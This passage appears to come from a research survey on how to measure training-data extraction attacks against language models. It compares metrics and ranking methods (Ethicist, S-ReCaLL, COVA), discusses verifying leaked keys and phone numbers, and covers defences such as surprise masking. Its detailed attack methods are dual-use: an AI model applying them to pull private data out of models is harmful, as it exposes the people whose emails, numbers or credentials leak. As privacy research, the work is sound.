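Longer lists added little beyond 20 candidates.

The first two rows bound how much the ability to choose matters here. With a budget of 1, the attacker has no choice to make, so 18% is the accuracy of a single guess. An attacker with no verifier can always fall back on that guess, and one who chose perfectly from the list of 20 would reach 38%. Accounting for the ability to choose therefore cuts the risk estimate by about half at most. Assuming that the attacker picks at random from the 20 would have cut it much further, to about 2%.

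Patil and colleagues did not measure how well anyone could pick the true answer from the candidates. In their example, the candidates for the university's location include "the", "downtown", London, Dublin, Catalonia and Switzerland as well as Spain. Someone who knows that the answer is a country can rule out nearly all of these. But that person could also have guessed Spain from the word "Madrid" in the question, without access to GPT-J. The experiment has no baseline for guessing without the model, so its figures don't separate answers the model still stored from answers that anyone could have guessed.

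Another way to delete a fact is to plant a false answer. With ROME, this left the true answer on the white-box list (made with access to the weights) more than 99% of the time for CounterFact facts, by far the worst result of the six kinds of edit tried. For zsRE facts, it did so 21% or 45% of the time, depending on the attack. Under the rephrasing attack, however, planting a false answer had the best CounterFact result of the six, at 20%.

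The 99% is worrying if the attacker has a verifier. Without one, the planted answer acts as a decoy, like the popular false city in case A, because the edited model gives it almost every time it is asked the original question. It is unknown whether an attacker with the weights could tell that the planted answer is false. The most successful defence against white-box attacks flattened the token probabilities in the middle layers and cut the Probability Delta attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrasing still recovered 28% of the facts.

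### How much of a secret a short list gives away

Another argument for counting any hit doesn't depend on a verifier. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. A seven-digit phone number holds log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3 bits, and a list of ten candidates that includes it leaves log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, unknown. The list therefore reveals about 20 bits, or 86% of the secret, before the attacker dials anything. Three or four more halvings would identify the number, and an attacker who knows which part of town the person lives in may already be able to make one or two of them.

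This calculation assumes that every list contains the true number. If only 38% of the lists did, and the attacker couldn't tell which, a list would reveal about 6.6 bits on average.

A more serious objection is that a list can contain the true answer even if the model never learned it. For example, a list of all eight common blood types almost always includes the patient's, but it reveals nothing about the patient. A model asked for many candidates may fill its list with likely guesses in the same way.

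Counting in bits avoids the mistake, because a list that would be the same for everybody reveals zero bits, however often it contains the right answer. The information argument justifies counting a hit when a blind guesser would probably have missed, as with a random phone number. For birthplaces, or the country of a university with Madrid in its name, an evaluator has to subtract the blind guesser's hit rate first.

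### Which secrets an attacker can check

How much a list is worth to an attacker depends on the kind of secret, as the following rough classification shows.

| Secret | How an attacker can check it | Cost of a wrong guess to the attacker | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Try it on the service | Almost nothing until a lockout | Presence, with k up to the number of tries |
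| Phone number | Call it or look up its owner | A minute, and perhaps a warning to the victim | Presence for a short list |
| Home address | Search public records or go there | Hours, and the risk of being seen | Presence for a very short list |
| Medical fact | Usually only through the patient, a doctor or the records | Often the attacker never finds out | Single-answer accuracy or calibrated ranking |
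| Rumour | Perhaps nobody can settle it | Little, since a false rumour can do the same damage | Neither measure captures the harm |

Access keys, the strings that let one program use another company's service, are the clearest case for counting any hit. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched saved copies of popular web pages for exposed keys. It used a scanning tool called TruffleHog to automatically send a harmless request to the service that had issued each key, such as Slack, Stripe or OpenAI, and counted the key as valid if the service confirmed it. The code-hosting site GitHub checks leaked keys in the same way. According to its *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot*, these checks at one point validated roughly 80% of new alerts. An attacker could run a thousand candidate keys through a similar script to find any that work.

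But not every key has such a check. CIO Influence (2026) reports an estimate by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, that vendors provide no validation mechanism for about 46% of critical secrets. GitHub started with the most common types of key, which may explain much of the difference. GitGuardian also found that 64% of the valid secrets from 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026, so a key that a model memorised years ago may still work.

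Researchers have tested keys from a model's output against live services, but only on a small scale. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) obtained 8,127 suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The suggestions contained 2,702 strings that looked like real credentials, and the researchers found 200 of these on GitHub. They tested only three kinds of sandbox key (a key for a test environment). Two keys worked, and both were examples that Stripe, a payments company, prints in its documentation.

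That is weak evidence that Copilot outputs keys worth stealing, since nobody lost a secret and most of the 2,702 strings went untested. It does show that an attacker would need to know little in advance, because one who wants any working key can try them all and ignore the failures.

Phone numbers are slower to check, but a second chatbot may help. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked several chatbots for his details. ChatGPT gave him a number and an address that had once been his, apparently from a public-records request he made in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Gemini refused to give out his number, but it correctly named him when he typed in one of his numbers and asked whose it was. An attacker could therefore collect candidate numbers from one chatbot and ask another who owns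 each. Novak tested Gemini with only one number, which he gives out freely, so the result doesn't establish how often this would work for a private number.

Evaluators would also have trouble scoring his old number, which would be a hit against an answer key from a few years ago and a miss against a current one. Anyone who called it would quickly find out that it was out of date.

Medical facts are near the other end. An attacker with a list of five possible diagnoses for a politician has no login page to try them on, and the people who could settle the matter have reasons not to. The demand by Seyitoğlu and colleagues that an attack pinpoint the answer has the most force here. (Users who want dangerous technical knowledge may have ways to check it, but often only by trying it out.)

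### Harm from the wrong answers

Both presence at k and single-answer accuracy give a false answer a score of zero, even though it can do harm. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes messages received by a Spanish engineer whose number Gemini kept giving out. One woman demanded a refund from an online pharmacy. Other people asked him about an order of mangoes and where to bring a car for cleaning.

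Another woman asked about a laser treatment for vaginal symptoms of menopause in a message that showed her name and photograph. She revealed this health information to a stranger because the chatbot's number for the clinic was wrong. An evaluator checking that number against the clinic's real one would have recorded no leak.

Lists multiply this kind of harm. An attacker who calls the 12 numbers from the earlier example one by one reaches 5.5 wrong numbers on average before finding the right one. An attacker who harasses all 12 at once reaches 11 wrong numbers, or 12 if the true number isn't on the list. Some of the wrong numbers may be out of service, but the rest belong to people unconnected to the victim. Defences that plant false answers have the same problem. If a developer hides a person's phone number behind a plausible decoy, the decoy's owner will get the calls.

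## Experiments on memorised text: picking the true continuation

An attacker who wants the rest of a private email or an unpublished manuscript usually can't check an answer against an outside source, so they have to choose among the candidates using the model alone. Researchers have measured how well this works by having models complete passages from their own training data. In these experiments, when the model has produced the true ending, the probability it gives each candidate is usually enough to pick that ending out, but it is much harder to tell which lists of candidates contain a true ending.

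### From GPT-2 to a public contest

In their attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues set the pattern that later papers call generate-then-rank. They generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways, ranked each set separately by six scores, and inspected 100 of the top 1,000 samples for each of the 18 combinations. Of these 1,800 candidates, 604 were training text.

The choice of score made a large difference. When GPT-2 started from an empty prompt, only nine of the 100 candidates selected by its own probabilities were training text. GPT-2 also gives a high probability to repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over. The researchers corrected for this by comparing GPT-2's score with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks a lot. With this correction, 59 of 100 candidates were training text, rising to 67 when GPT-2 was prompted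 with snippets of web text.

In Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), entrants tried to extract particular passages rather than any training text. The target was GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. Entrants received the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages and had to supply the next 50 exactly. The organisers chose passages that were "somewhat easy-to-extract".

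The scoring rule falls between presence at k and single-answer accuracy. Entrants could submit several endings for one passage, or none, but they had to rank all their guesses by confidence. The organisers stopped counting at the 100th wrong guess, so true endings ranked after that point earned no credit.

One entry shows how much the result depends on the counting method. In *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) generated 100 endings for each of 1,000 held-out test passages. The true ending was among the 100 for 66.9% of the passages and had the lowest loss for 49.8%. When they ranked those lowest-loss endings with a trained classifier and stopped at the 100th error, they had the true ending for 40.5% of the passages.

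They describe that last figure as recall at a 10% false-positive rate, but they get 10% by dividing the 100 errors by all 1,000 passages. The usual false-positive rate divides by the number of false answers, about 502 here, which gives about 20%. Precision at that point was about 80%, with 405 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

### Better rankings

In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) found on the same benchmark that the true ending is not always the most probable candidate in its list. They tried several ways to improve the ranking. The most useful was to give a candidate a bonus for each token to which the model had assigned a probability above 0.9 and a clear lead over the alternatives, on the theory that models produce memorised text with unusual confidence. This raised single-answer accuracy from 37.0% to 40.6%.

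The zlib comparison, which had worked well on GPT-2, raised accuracy only to 37.1%. Endings for the same passage probably compress about equally well, so the comparison does little to separate them. Ignoring tokens with extreme probabilities also gave 37.1%. Tuning the sampling settings raised accuracy to 49.4%.

But the tuning gave an attacker hardly any more answers to be sure of. Yu and colleagues report "recall" as the share of right answers among the guesses made up to the 100th error, which most researchers would call precision. In counts, that is about 326 right answers before the 100th error with the original settings and about 327 with the tuned ones. Tuning produced 124 more true answers across the 1,000 passages, but nearly all of them ranked below the 100th error, mixed in with false ones.

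Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023), in *ETHICIST*, tried to improve the order. They point out that an ending's probability depends on the kind of text as well as on memorization. A passage full of common phrases gets a high probability anyway, so an attacker can't fairly compare raw probabilities between passages. Their attack, Ethicist, compares each ending only with the other endings sampled for the same passage:

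Cᵢ = rᵢPᵢ / (r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + … + r_M P_M), where Pᵢ = exp(−|Tᵢ| × Lᵢ)

rᵢ is the number of times ending i appeared, |Tᵢ| is its length in tokens, Lᵢ is its average loss per token, and M is the number of different endings. So Pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the whole ending. The attacker picks the ending with the highest C and uses that C as the confidence in it.

Suppose one ending comes up 74 times in 100 samples and has a probability of 0.02, while another comes up ten times and has a probability of 0.03. If the rest are negligible, the first gets a confidence of (74 × 0.02)/(74 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.03), or 0.83, although the second would rank higher on likelihood alone. A less likely ending can come up more often because samplers tend to avoid unlikely tokens, so an ending that contains even one of them rarely comes up, however probable its other tokens are. In a real example from Zhang,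 Wen and Huang, the true ending came up 74 times despite having a higher loss than its rival.

With no other change to the attack, the formula had about the same single-answer accuracy as likelihood (50.9% against 51.3%), but it raised the share of passages answered correctly before the 100th error from 32.2% to 38.0%. Comparing GPT-Neo's probabilities with a second model's did almost as well on this second measure, at 37.4%. Counting repetitions therefore helped in deciding which lists to trust, though it was little help in choosing an answer within a list.

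Ethicist also uses a soft prompt, a set of artificial tokens that the attacker places before the passage and tunes so that the model completes known training passages better. This requires access to the model's internals and, in the experiment, 12,600 passages with known endings. Together, the two methods reached 62.8% accuracy, and 53.8% before the 100th error. The true ending was among the 100 samples for 69% of the passages, so having to choose one reduced the attacker's accuracy by only about six percentage points.

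The paper calls its confidence "calibrated", but it isn't by the usual definition. The confidences for one passage always add up to 1, even when every ending on the list is false. Right answers had an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.67, for an overall average of about 0.85. An attacker who read the scores as probabilities would therefore expect about 85% of the answers to be true, when only 63% were.

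### Eleven ways to rank 20 endings

Al Sahili and colleagues compared ranking methods more systematically. They had GPT-Neo 1.3B generate 20 endings for each of 1,000 passages from the contest, then ranked the endings by eleven scores. They repeated this for six ways of sampling. The composite method, which combines sampling settings that Yu and colleagues had tuned, was among the best.

The best combination of sampling method and score had a single-answer accuracy of 51.0%. Plain likelihood with the composite method reached 50.8%. Some of the elaborate scores did worse, including one that compares an ending's probability with that of the same text in lower case (43.7%).

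Generating more endings soon stopped helping too. Under likelihood ranking, accuracy was 45.0% with one sample, 49.7% with five, 50.8% with 20 and 51.1% with 100. The model itself seems to limit accuracy, because an attacker who ranks enough samples by likelihood ends up with roughly the model's most likely ending. Yu and colleagues searched for that ending more directly with beam search, which keeps the few most likely partial endings at every step, and also got 51%. For the other half of the passages, the most likely ending was generally false, and scores calculated from the same model's probabilities rarely corrected the error.

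Larger models leaked more, with accuracy under likelihood ranking rising from 19.8% for a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters to 70.6% for GPT-J, with six billion. The best score did not beat likelihood by more than about half a percentage point at any model size. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, likelihood reached 49.0% and the best score 49.2%.

### Deciding which answers to believe

At 51% accuracy, almost half of the attacker's chosen answers are false. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore added a confirmation step, in which the attacker scores the top answer for each passage again and accepts it only if the score exceeds a threshold. They used the same eleven scores. Here the choice of score mattered more, as the composite method shows:

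| Score | True ending ranked first | AUROC of the confirmation step | True answers accepted when 5% of false ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 50.8% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| S-ReCaLL | 50.9% | 87.9% | 40.9% |
| Min-K% | 51.0% | 83.9% | 38.3% |
| ReCaLL | 50.8% | 68.8% | 16.5% |
| Min-K%++ | 47.3% | 55.7% | 6.5% |

Min-K% scores an ending using only the least likely fifth of its tokens, because even these should be fairly likely in a memorised text. Min-K%++ adjusts this score for how the model spreads its probability at each point. ReCaLL compares a text's likelihood with and without an unrelated passage in front of it. S-ReCaLL, which Al Sahili and colleagues introduced, compares an ending's likelihood after its true beginning with its likelihood on its own. A memorised ending should become much easier to predict when the model is given the words that preceded it in training.

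ReCaLL ranks the endings for a given passage as well as likelihood does, but it is far worse at telling which passages have a true answer. An evaluator therefore can't predict success at the confirmation step from success at the ranking step.

For 1,000 passages, about 508 of the top answers are true and 492 are false. Multiplying the paper's rates for S-ReCaLL by those two numbers gives the counts below, which show what an attacker would end up with. The paper does not give these counts itself.

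| What the attacker accepts | True answers | False answers | Precision | Passages with an accepted true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every top answer | 508 | 492 | 51% | 51% |
| Loose threshold (95% of true answers pass) | 483 | 207 | 70% | 48% |
| Strict threshold (5% of false answers pass) | 208 | 25 | 89% | 21% |

An evaluator would report a leak for 51% of the passages if they counted every true top answer, but for only 21% if they counted just the answers the attacker can be about 89% confident in.

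An attacker who loses no more from a mistake than they gain from a success should also act on the answers between the strict and the loose threshold. Of these, 275 are true and 182 are false, so each has about a 60% chance of being true. Including them brings the figure to 48%. Below the loose threshold, 25 answers are true and 285 are false, so they are worth acting on only if the attacker loses almost nothing from a mistake.

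The 15,000 passages gave similar results. S-ReCaLL's AUROC was 87.5%, and it accepted 44.8% of the true answers while accepting 5% of the false ones. The same arithmetic gives confirmed leaks for about 22% of the passages, at a precision of about 90%. Al Sahili and colleagues also used this set to test whether the true answers could be identified from their wording alone. A classifier given only the words that occurred, without GPT-Neo's probabilities, reached an AUROC of 64.2%. True and false endings therefore differ somewhat in wording, but most of the signal comes from the model.

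### Phone numbers in fine-tuned models

The same researchers then tried to recover phone numbers. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on emails from the energy company Enron. They placed 2,000 samples that each contained a phone number among 14,500 ordinary emails, and repeated some of these samples up to five times. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and generated the continuation with greedy decoding.

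Llama produced the right number for 33.5% of the samples that appeared once in the fine-tuning data, and Qwen for 44.8%. For samples that appeared five times, the figures were 73.6% and 94.4%. Enron's emails have been public for years, so some of the numbers may also have been in the models' earlier training data. If so, these results overstate the risk from a single appearance.

Greedy decoding gives one number per prompt, so the attacker only has to decide whether to believe it. Plain likelihood was good at this, with an AUROC of 0.906 on Llama and 0.913 on Qwen, so a right number scored higher than a wrong one about 91% of the time. S-ReCaLL did slightly better on Qwen (0.927) and worse on Llama (0.871).

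These figures don't include acceptance rates at a strict threshold, so they can't show how many phone numbers an attacker could be nearly sure of. That matters less for phone numbers, because an attacker can check them by calling. The score would mostly help the attacker decide which to call first.

### Why a long match nearly proves itself

All these experiments count a success when the model's output matches the true text. A match could also happen by chance, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give a rough limit on how often. They imagine a writer who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on the writer's work. Suppose the developer did not, and that all plausible outputs are about equally likely. Then

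chance of a false match ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible outputs.

If two tokens were equally plausible at every step, there would be 1,024 possible ten-token endings and about 10¹⁵ possible 50-token endings. If a tester tried 100 prompts, the limit would be about 10% for the short ending and less than one in ten trillion for the long one.

Length matters only because there are usually more possible long continuations than short ones. A model given "1 2 3 4" will keep counting, so a match with a page of consecutive numbers would prove nothing. A random eight-digit phone number is short, but a match with it is strong evidence if the tester used only a few prompts.

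Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured chance matches directly. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave it the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and of 5,000 passages from articles dated after the data ends.

| Length of the ending | Exact matches, training passages | False-positive rate from newer passages |
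|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent leaks with ten-token endings, but it accounts for almost none with 50-token endings. The 0.04% comes from a single match, which turned out to involve text that was in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues raise an objection that applies to this test. They warn that newer text differs from the training text because it covers new events and sometimes new topics. If that makes the newer passages harder to predict, chance matches on older ones could be more common than 1.84%. The difference would have to be enormous, however, to undermine the result for long endings. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) instead tested Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted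 books, using books that other models had trained on. It concluded that its method did not mistakenly register extraction.

The number of prompts a tester tries also matters. Some researchers search for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen text and count a success if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method also worked for a basketball player's statement from the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have seen. A tester with enough freedom to search can therefore extract text that the model never memorised.

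### Who can use a long match

A long match is convincing only to someone who has the original text, because the false answers in Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment were also 50 tokens long. Repetition helps somewhat. The right answers that Ethicist selected came up 85 times in 100 samples on average, but the wrong ones still came up about 30 times.

Someone who has the text can also detect memorisation that an attacker could never exploit. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They compared it with a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. They counted a stretch of the novel as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any stretch of the newer book. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was likely enough to appear word for word within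 100,000 attempts.

An attack fails on the rest at the first step, because the true text never enters the candidate set. A rights holder who wants the book removed has good reason to cite the 68.5%. Someone trying to read the book through the model could recover at most the 12.3%, and would also have to recognise the right passages among a huge number of wrong ones.

Low loss alone is weaker evidence than a long match. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that for a large commercial model, nobody can work out how often membership inference would wrongly indicate that the developer trained on a text, because that would require retraining the model without the text. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented alternative, since the name is all over the web. They do accept membership inference as a filter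 inside an extraction attack. If the attacker can check candidates afterwards, the filter only has to shorten the list, and some false positives are acceptable.

### Easy targets and missing labels

The 51% and 21% figures apply to passages that the contest's organisers picked because GPT-Neo would reproduce the ending exactly if given a beginning of the right length. Ordinary text is far less likely to leak. OLMo 2, a much larger model, completed only 0.74% of its Wikipedia passages.

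This affects precision as well as the number of leaks. Suppose the top answer were true for only 10 of 1,000 passages, and the strict threshold accepted true and false answers at the same rates as in the experiment. It would accept about four true answers and 50 false ones, so precision would fall from 89% to about 8%. The real drop might be smaller, because endings invented for passages the model has barely memorised may be easier to reject. Even so, an attacker who reused the contest's threshold could not expect nine out of ten accepted answers to be true.

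To set a better threshold, the attacker needs examples with known answers from the same kind of text. Al Sahili and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.913 by training a classifier on all their scores, but cautioned that an attacker typically wouldn't have the labelled examples this requires. Zhang, Wen and Huang consider such examples easy to find, since large training sets contain so much public text. That is reasonable for a model trained on web pages, but less convincing for one that a company has fine-tuned on its own emails, where public examples could give a misleading threshold.

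Most of these attackers could also see the probability of every token. A user of an ordinary chatbot usually sees only the text, and would have to rely mainly on repetition.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to today's largest models. Al Sahili and colleagues' ranking experiments used models of up to about seven billion parameters, and their confirmation tests used models of 1.5 billion or fewer. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial systems and counted only long, nearly exact passages to exclude coincidences. But it found those passages by comparing the output with the books, so it does not show how well an attacker without the books could pick them out.

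## Experiments on personal details and hidden instructions

A 50-token match with a training passage is almost never a coincidence, but a match with an email address may be. Anyone who knows where Maria Keller works, and that her employer writes addresses as first name, dot, last name, can guess her address without having seen it. A language model can do the same, so a correct address alone doesn't show whether the model remembered it or guessed it.

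Much of the research on this problem uses the Enron emails, and the usual test set makes addresses easier to guess. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) found that the set's 3,333 people shared only 404 email domains (the part after the @), and that 30 domains covered about 45% of the people. The part before the @ often follows one of a few predictable patterns. The researchers therefore kept one person per domain and tested attacks on 308 people.

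They also tested phone numbers, which are much harder to guess. The figures below are for GPT-J, whose original training data included the Enron emails. A hit means the right answer came up at least once in 256 queries.

| What the attacker gives the model | Email address found | Phone number found |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person's name | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| The text that came before the detail in training | 39.0% | 11.7% |

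An attacker given only a name finds email addresses 28 times as often as phone numbers, but the ratio falls to about three when the attacker has the original text. This fits the idea that guesswork matters most to an attacker who has little else to go on, though the two tests used different people.

The closest Nakka and colleagues came to testing a model that had never seen the addresses was a LLaMA model fine-tuned on Enron emails after software had removed the personal details. Given only a name, that model produced the right address for 17.2% of people in 256 queries, compared with 30.2% for a model fine-tuned on the full emails. With the best single query, the figures were 3.5% and 10.7%. So fine-tuning on the full emails tripled the hit rate for one query but less than doubled it for 256. Not all of the 17.2% is guesswork, because such software misses some addresses and others may have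 been in LLaMA's earlier training data.

### Subtracting the guess

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) avoided this uncertainty by inventing the personal details. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to fictional people, and had a language model extend each exchange into a conversation that used the person's details, for example to draft an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on the conversations. Each fictional person appeared in two or three of them on average.

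The COVA attack is designed to extract a person's city, email address or date of birth. The attacker needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, and starts with an unfinished sentence such as "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is". COVA extends many partial answers at once, drops those that don't fit the format, and keeps the most likely complete ones. Extending many partial answers helps because the beginning of a true answer can look less likely than the beginning of a false one. For example, "12/1" may be more likely than "12/3" even though "12/31" is more likely than "12/11", so a search that discarded "12/3" early would miss "12/31".

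The second step deals with guesswork. A model may rank Chicago highly for everybody simply because many people live there. COVA therefore compares each candidate's likelihood after the sentence about the target with its likelihood after a generic one, such as "The date of birth is":

score(C) = log P(C | target prompt) − log P(C | generic prompt)

Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 4% when the prompt names Todd Vasquez and 5% when the prompt is generic, while Gainesville gets 0.4% and 0.04%. By likelihood alone, Chicago leads ten to one. But the name makes Chicago slightly less likely and Gainesville ten times as likely, so Chicago scores −0.22 and Gainesville scores 2.30. If a city's probability for a named person is roughly its general popularity multiplied by a factor for what the model associates with that person, the subtraction cancels the popularity and leaves the factor.

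The score is therefore a sign of memory rather than the chance that the answer is true. A town whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 would score 4.6 and beat Gainesville, although it would almost certainly be wrong. COVA limits this problem by reranking only the 10 most likely cities or the 20 most likely dates. The generic prompt also contains no name, so it can't correct for guesses that the model bases on the name. Email addresses depend so heavily on names that Furukawa and Oprea skipped the second step for them.

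To measure how much came from fine-tuning, they ran the same attack on the model before and after it. They tried six levels of attacker knowledge, all of which included the name. These are the results for cities in the medical data:

| What the attacker knows besides the name | True city in the top 5, before → after | True city in the top 50, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The training conversation without its personal details | 0.9% → 3.3% | 8.0% → 22.6% |
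| The subject and format of the conversations, but nothing about this person | 1.3% → 2.8% | 7.6% → 22.3% |
| A summary of the person's symptoms | 0.1% → 2.3% | 12.1% → 20.0% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 0.3% → 2.6% | 12.2% → 19.8% |
| Age, gender and similar facts | 0.4% → 2.6% | 12.4% → 20.9% |
| Nothing | 0.4% → 2.5% | 11.1% → 15.7% |

Imitating the format of the conversations put the true answer in the top 50 almost as often as having the person's own conversation did. Dates of birth were much harder to extract. The true date was in the top 50 for at most 2.6% of people at any level of attacker knowledge.

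In the legal data, fine-tuning raised the attacker's success only slightly. An attacker with a few keywords had the true city in the top 50 for 32.6% of people before fine-tuning and 34.2% after. The researchers had already left out New York and Los Angeles, which the original model predicted for nearly everyone.

An attacker without the answer key would have trouble using these lists. When the attacker had only a name, the top 50 answers included the true email address for 15.9% of people, and the top five included it for 4.6%. The paper doesn't report how often the first answer was right, but that rate can't be higher than the rate for the top five. So counting only the first answer would cut the estimated risk to less than a third for email addresses and less than a sixth for cities.

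That limit may not hold for larger models. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms, fine-tuning raised the top-five rate for email addresses by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 points in a version twice the size.

No experiment tested the subtraction alone, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. It reorders only the first ten or 20 candidates, which can't change which ones are in the top 25 or top 50, so COVA's gains there over older search methods must come from its wider search. Only the top-five results for cities and dates could reflect the subtraction. Given just a name, the best older method had the true city in its top five for 1.3% of people in the medical data, and COVA did for 2.5%. But the two methods also searched differently, so that gain may not come from the subtraction.

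Some attackers couldn't use the subtraction anyway. Furukawa and Oprea had to drop it when they attacked a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its interface doesn't let users score a candidate of their choice under a second prompt. Fine-tuning still raised the share of people whose email address was in the top 50 from 5.5% to 13.2%.

### Counting any hit

Other researchers count a success if the true answer appears anywhere in the outputs, whether or not the attacker could identify it. Given only a name, Nakka and colleagues found 14.0% of the email addresses in 256 queries to GPT-J, but their best single query found 2.6%. An attacker who picked one of the 256 outputs at random would therefore find no more than 2.6% on average, while an attacker who could always recognise the true address would find 14.0%. The 2.6% slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve, since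 the researchers used the true addresses to identify the best query.

They acknowledge that the outputs are only candidates, and that the attacker would have to identify the true one by ranking them or checking by hand. They didn't test a ranking, although plain likelihood separated right from wrong phone numbers well in Al Sahili and colleagues' test.

They also tested an attacker who learned which addresses were right, perhaps by sending emails, and used the confirmed ones to tune the next round of prompts. Over ten rounds, the average success rates of the four prompt templates rose from 4–7% to 8–11%. A verifier can therefore help an attacker find other people's addresses as well as sort the answers already extracted.

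In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024) varied the model instead. Developers often release a model in several sizes and update it over time, and each version may leak different parts of the same training data. The researchers took 2,000 personal details from the Pile, prompted the models with the text just before each one, and counted a success if the right detail appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens.

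| Models the attacker can query | Details found |
|---|---|
| The best single model | 22.2% |
| Several sizes | 31.0% |
| Several checkpoints (versions saved during training) | 33.1% |

An attacker who trusted only the best model would therefore keep about two-thirds of the hits. But they would need to know which model was best and find the right name or number in a passage of up to 100 tokens.

An attacker who looks for agreement between checkpoints might not recover the rest. The extra 11 percentage points come entirely from details the best model missed, and perhaps only one or two checkpoints produced some of them. An attacker who demanded broad agreement would discard those. More and colleagues say they verified hits against the truth, and that a real attacker would have to spend resources on both generating the extra outputs and checking them. They did not measure how many of the details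 a model could have guessed from the preceding text.

Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, had a much better baseline. They wanted to stop a model from learning private values in its training data. In their method, a second model, not trained on the private data, marks stretches of text to which it assigns low probability, and the main model is not trained to predict those stretches. To test this, they inserted 100 invented usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery credentials into programming conversations, each 100 times, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on those conversations.

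The attacker got roughly the first three-quarters of each value and sampled up to 128 endings. The attack counted as a success if at least one ending was close to the true one.

| Masking during fine-tuning | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 49.3% | 66.3% |
| Light, set to catch half of the private text | 22.3% | 27.0% | 32.7% |
| Heavy, set to catch 95% of it | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
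| Exactly the private values | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model in the last row was given the same conversations but was never trained to predict the private values. It therefore measures how well a model can guess them, and in 128 tries it never came close. Nearly all of the 66.3% must come from memorization.

The table also shows that the choice of counting method can change how effective a defence appears. Light masking halves the risk when measured by presence at 128, but it only reduces the accuracy of one sample from 24.7% to 22.3%. This is probably because light masking missed some values altogether, which the model learned well enough to give on the first try, but removed many of the values that had surfaced only occasionally. The defence would therefore hinder an attacker who could check 128 endings, but would make little difference to one who had to trust a single ending.

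Success also depended on the kind of value. Without masking, the attack recovered 94.7% of the folder paths and 74.7% of the recovery credentials but only 9.3% of the usernames. The paper gives "afarrell_260" as an example of a username. If the hidden part was always a three-digit number, 128 different blind guesses would find it about 13% of the time, so if a service allowed that many tries, a 9.3% recovery rate would not be evidence of a leak. Blind guessing would almost never find a long random credential.

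A near match is also less useful for some values than for others. An attacker can probably use a folder path with one wrong letter, but a recovery credential with one wrong character won't open an account. Counting only exact matches lowers the figure from 66.3% to 54.3%.

### Counting the false answers too

All of these studies report how many secrets an attack finds, but not how many false answers it also produces. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* reports both. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. The experiments fine-tuned two diffusion models on 10,000 Enron emails, hid half of each 100-token passage, and compared the email addresses in the models' output with the hidden ones.

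| Text shown to the model (LLaDA-8B) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The first half of the passage | 1.95% | 33.7% |
| The first and last quarters | 6.33% | 27.9% |

Showing the model both ends tripled recall. Precision may have fallen slightly, but it varied too much between training runs to be sure.

These two numbers together are a better measure of an attack's usefulness than recall alone. If there were 1,000 hidden addresses, the second row would mean a list of about 227, of which 63 were true. A scammer would find that list useful, since emailing all 227 is easy. With 50 COVA candidates for each of 1,000 people, the list would have 50,000 addresses and about 159 true ones, a precision of 0.3%. COVA had the harder task, since its attacker had only names, but it would look like the more dangerous attack on recall alone (15.9% against 6.3%).

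Guesswork contributed very little here. On emails that the model had not been trained on, recall was 0.11% with both ends showing.

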